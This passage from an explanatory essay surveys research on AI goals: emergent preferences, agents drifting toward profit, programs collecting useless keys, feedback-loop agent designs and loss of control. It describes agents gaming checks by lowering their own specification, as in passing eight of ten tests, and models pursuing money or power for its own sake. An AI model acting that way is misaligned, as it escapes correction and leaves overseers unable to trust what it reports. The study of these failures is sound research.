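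Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that didn't come from the prompt. In *Utility Engineering*, they asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then tried to assign each outcome a utility, a number that would help predict the choices, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows for an agent with consistent preferences. Larger models were more consistent, and a single utility scale predicted their choices better. Some results were disturbing. One model, for example, appeared to value lives in some countries more than in others.

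Critics replied that the question format may have created some of these preferences. A model that has to pick one of two options can't rate two lives as equal or decline to compare them. The princess's nod raised the same difficulty. Small changes in wording or in the order of the options can also change a model's answer. If a model simply picks whichever option comes first, averaging its answers across both orders will make it look indifferent, even though it hasn't compared the outcomes.

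These objections are strongest against particular results, such as the value of a life in one country compared with another. They less easily explain why larger models are more consistent, since models that answered at random would not become more consistent with size. But a model could give consistent answers because it has learned what people tend to say, without trying to bring about any of the outcomes. To show that a preference is a goal, researchers would need to find that it also guides what the model does, for example that the model takes more measurements when the outcome its answers favour is at stake.

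### Have trained systems acquired new final ends?

An AI system might come to pursue a subgoal for its own sake, as the boy at the piano did. Safety researchers call this intrinsification and worry about it most for subgoals such as making money or gaining power.

Arike and colleagues looked for early signs of it in their investment fund. They told a model whose main goal was to reduce emissions to make money first, because this would help it reduce emissions later, and to return to its main goal once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the models drifted from the main goal afterwards. They found evidence that models increasingly repeat the patterns in the record of a task as that record gets longer.

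Menon and colleagues ran a similar test with the two goals reversed, so that models first pursued low emissions and then had to switch to profit. Most of the newer models correctly identified when to switch. In the hardest version, where they took over from GPT-4o-mini, they invested new money for profit as instructed but did not sell the shares they already held. An investor who had come to care about low emissions for their own sake would surely have put the new money into clean companies too. The models' behaviour looks more like a failure to deal with holdings left over from the previous phase.

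The game-playing programs of 2022 resemble the pianist more closely. In one game, they had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce during training, so picking them up always made sense. When the researchers provided more keys than chests, the programs went on collecting keys they could not use. They were still pursuing something that had been useful only as a means. The useless key that distracted GPT-OSS-20B may be a milder case, though that model probably learned to pursue keys from text.

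MacDermott and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why such changes are hard to detect. Suppose the boy can affect whether he gets the bicycle only through how much he plays. Then, by their measure, he will appear at least as goal-directed towards playing as towards the bicycle, even if he hates playing. To discover what he wants, his parents would have to separate the two, perhaps by giving him the bicycle early. The researchers in the keys experiment did something similar by supplying more keys than the programs could use.

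If the programs did acquire a new end, they did not choose it, but neither did the pianist. Training strengthened whatever led the programs to open chests, including an attraction to keys. Nothing in these experiments resembles Kate's deliberate search for a career she could care about.

### The return of cybernetics

Designers of AI agents have begun to borrow from the feedback theories of the 1940s and 1950s. Before agents built on language models became common, *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (Muraven, 2017) proposed giving AI agents a hierarchy of feedback loops like the one psychologists attribute to people. Designers would specify only the highest goals, and the agent would discover lower ones through exploration.

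The psychologist Muraven thought an agent's highest goals should be many and conflicting, so that no single one could take over. He also wanted agents to tire of a goal. People can suppress their other wishes only for so long, which is why even someone absorbed in a video game eventually stops to do something else. An artificial agent with the same limit would be less likely to pursue one aim obsessively. This safeguard is appealing, but it depends on the other goals being good, and it would also interrupt useful work.

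In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that cybernetics could provide the science that agents built on language models lack. They adapt Ashby's two loops to the problem of drift. A fast loop keeps the agent on its current goal, and a slow loop revises the goal if the agent keeps failing to meet it.

For an agent that writes software, the fast loop would repeat the original specification every 20 to 50 steps and list which requirements are complete, unfinished or broken. If the same requirements stay broken through several checks, the slow loop takes over and may reformulate the goal, divide it into subgoals or ask a person what to do. Wang and colleagues want to keep the loops separate because an agent that never revises its goal is too rigid, while one that revises it during routine work may drift without limit.

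The slow loop is open to Locke's objection that the easiest way to remove an error is to lower the goal. Suppose an agent has to write a program that passes ten tests, but its program passes only eight. If the agent may change the specification, it can remove the error by requiring only eight. The slow loop therefore needs a standard that the agent can't rewrite, such as a person's approval. Wang and colleagues include this as an option, but then the person, rather than the loop, determines the goal in the hardest cases. Their paper is a proposal and a research agenda, so it isn't yet known how well agents built this way would behave.

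Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, distinguish agents from merely autonomous systems. An autonomous system, such as a Mars rover, can pursue assigned goals without help. An agent can also develop new goals from its own experience. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned from others to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open all sorts of objects.

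In 2024 they judged that language models were not yet agents, because people still decided what the models should do and learn. But they thought the characters in a simulated village, which were run by language models and had their own memories and plans, might count as agents within that village. By this standard, the Eko agents also have a reasonable claim to be agents, since they learned from their time on the island and invented challenges for themselves.

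But the standard depends on what counts as a new goal. If the monkey cracks open a new object to see whether there is food in it, it has only found a new subgoal, and Soar could already derive subgoals and learn from its own experience in the 1980s. If the monkey has come to enjoy cracking things open whether or not they contain food, it has a new final goal, which is much more impressive. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's description of the monkey's behaviour fits either reading, so their line between agents and merely autonomous systems could fall in very different places.

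*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that being in control means being able both to set plausible goals and to reliably achieve them. It calls whoever sets the goals an entity, and whatever the entity uses to achieve them a system. In the heated room, the occupant is the entity and the thermostat is part of the system. A farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry, so power over the fields does not by itself put him in control of whether he eats.

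Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. This raises the question of whether people who use an AI system still choose their own goals. Suppose a family lets an assistant program plan its meals, money and holidays, and after some years nobody in the family can say what they would want instead. The program may have followed its instructions perfectly and adopted no goals of its own, but the family has lost part of its ability to set goals.
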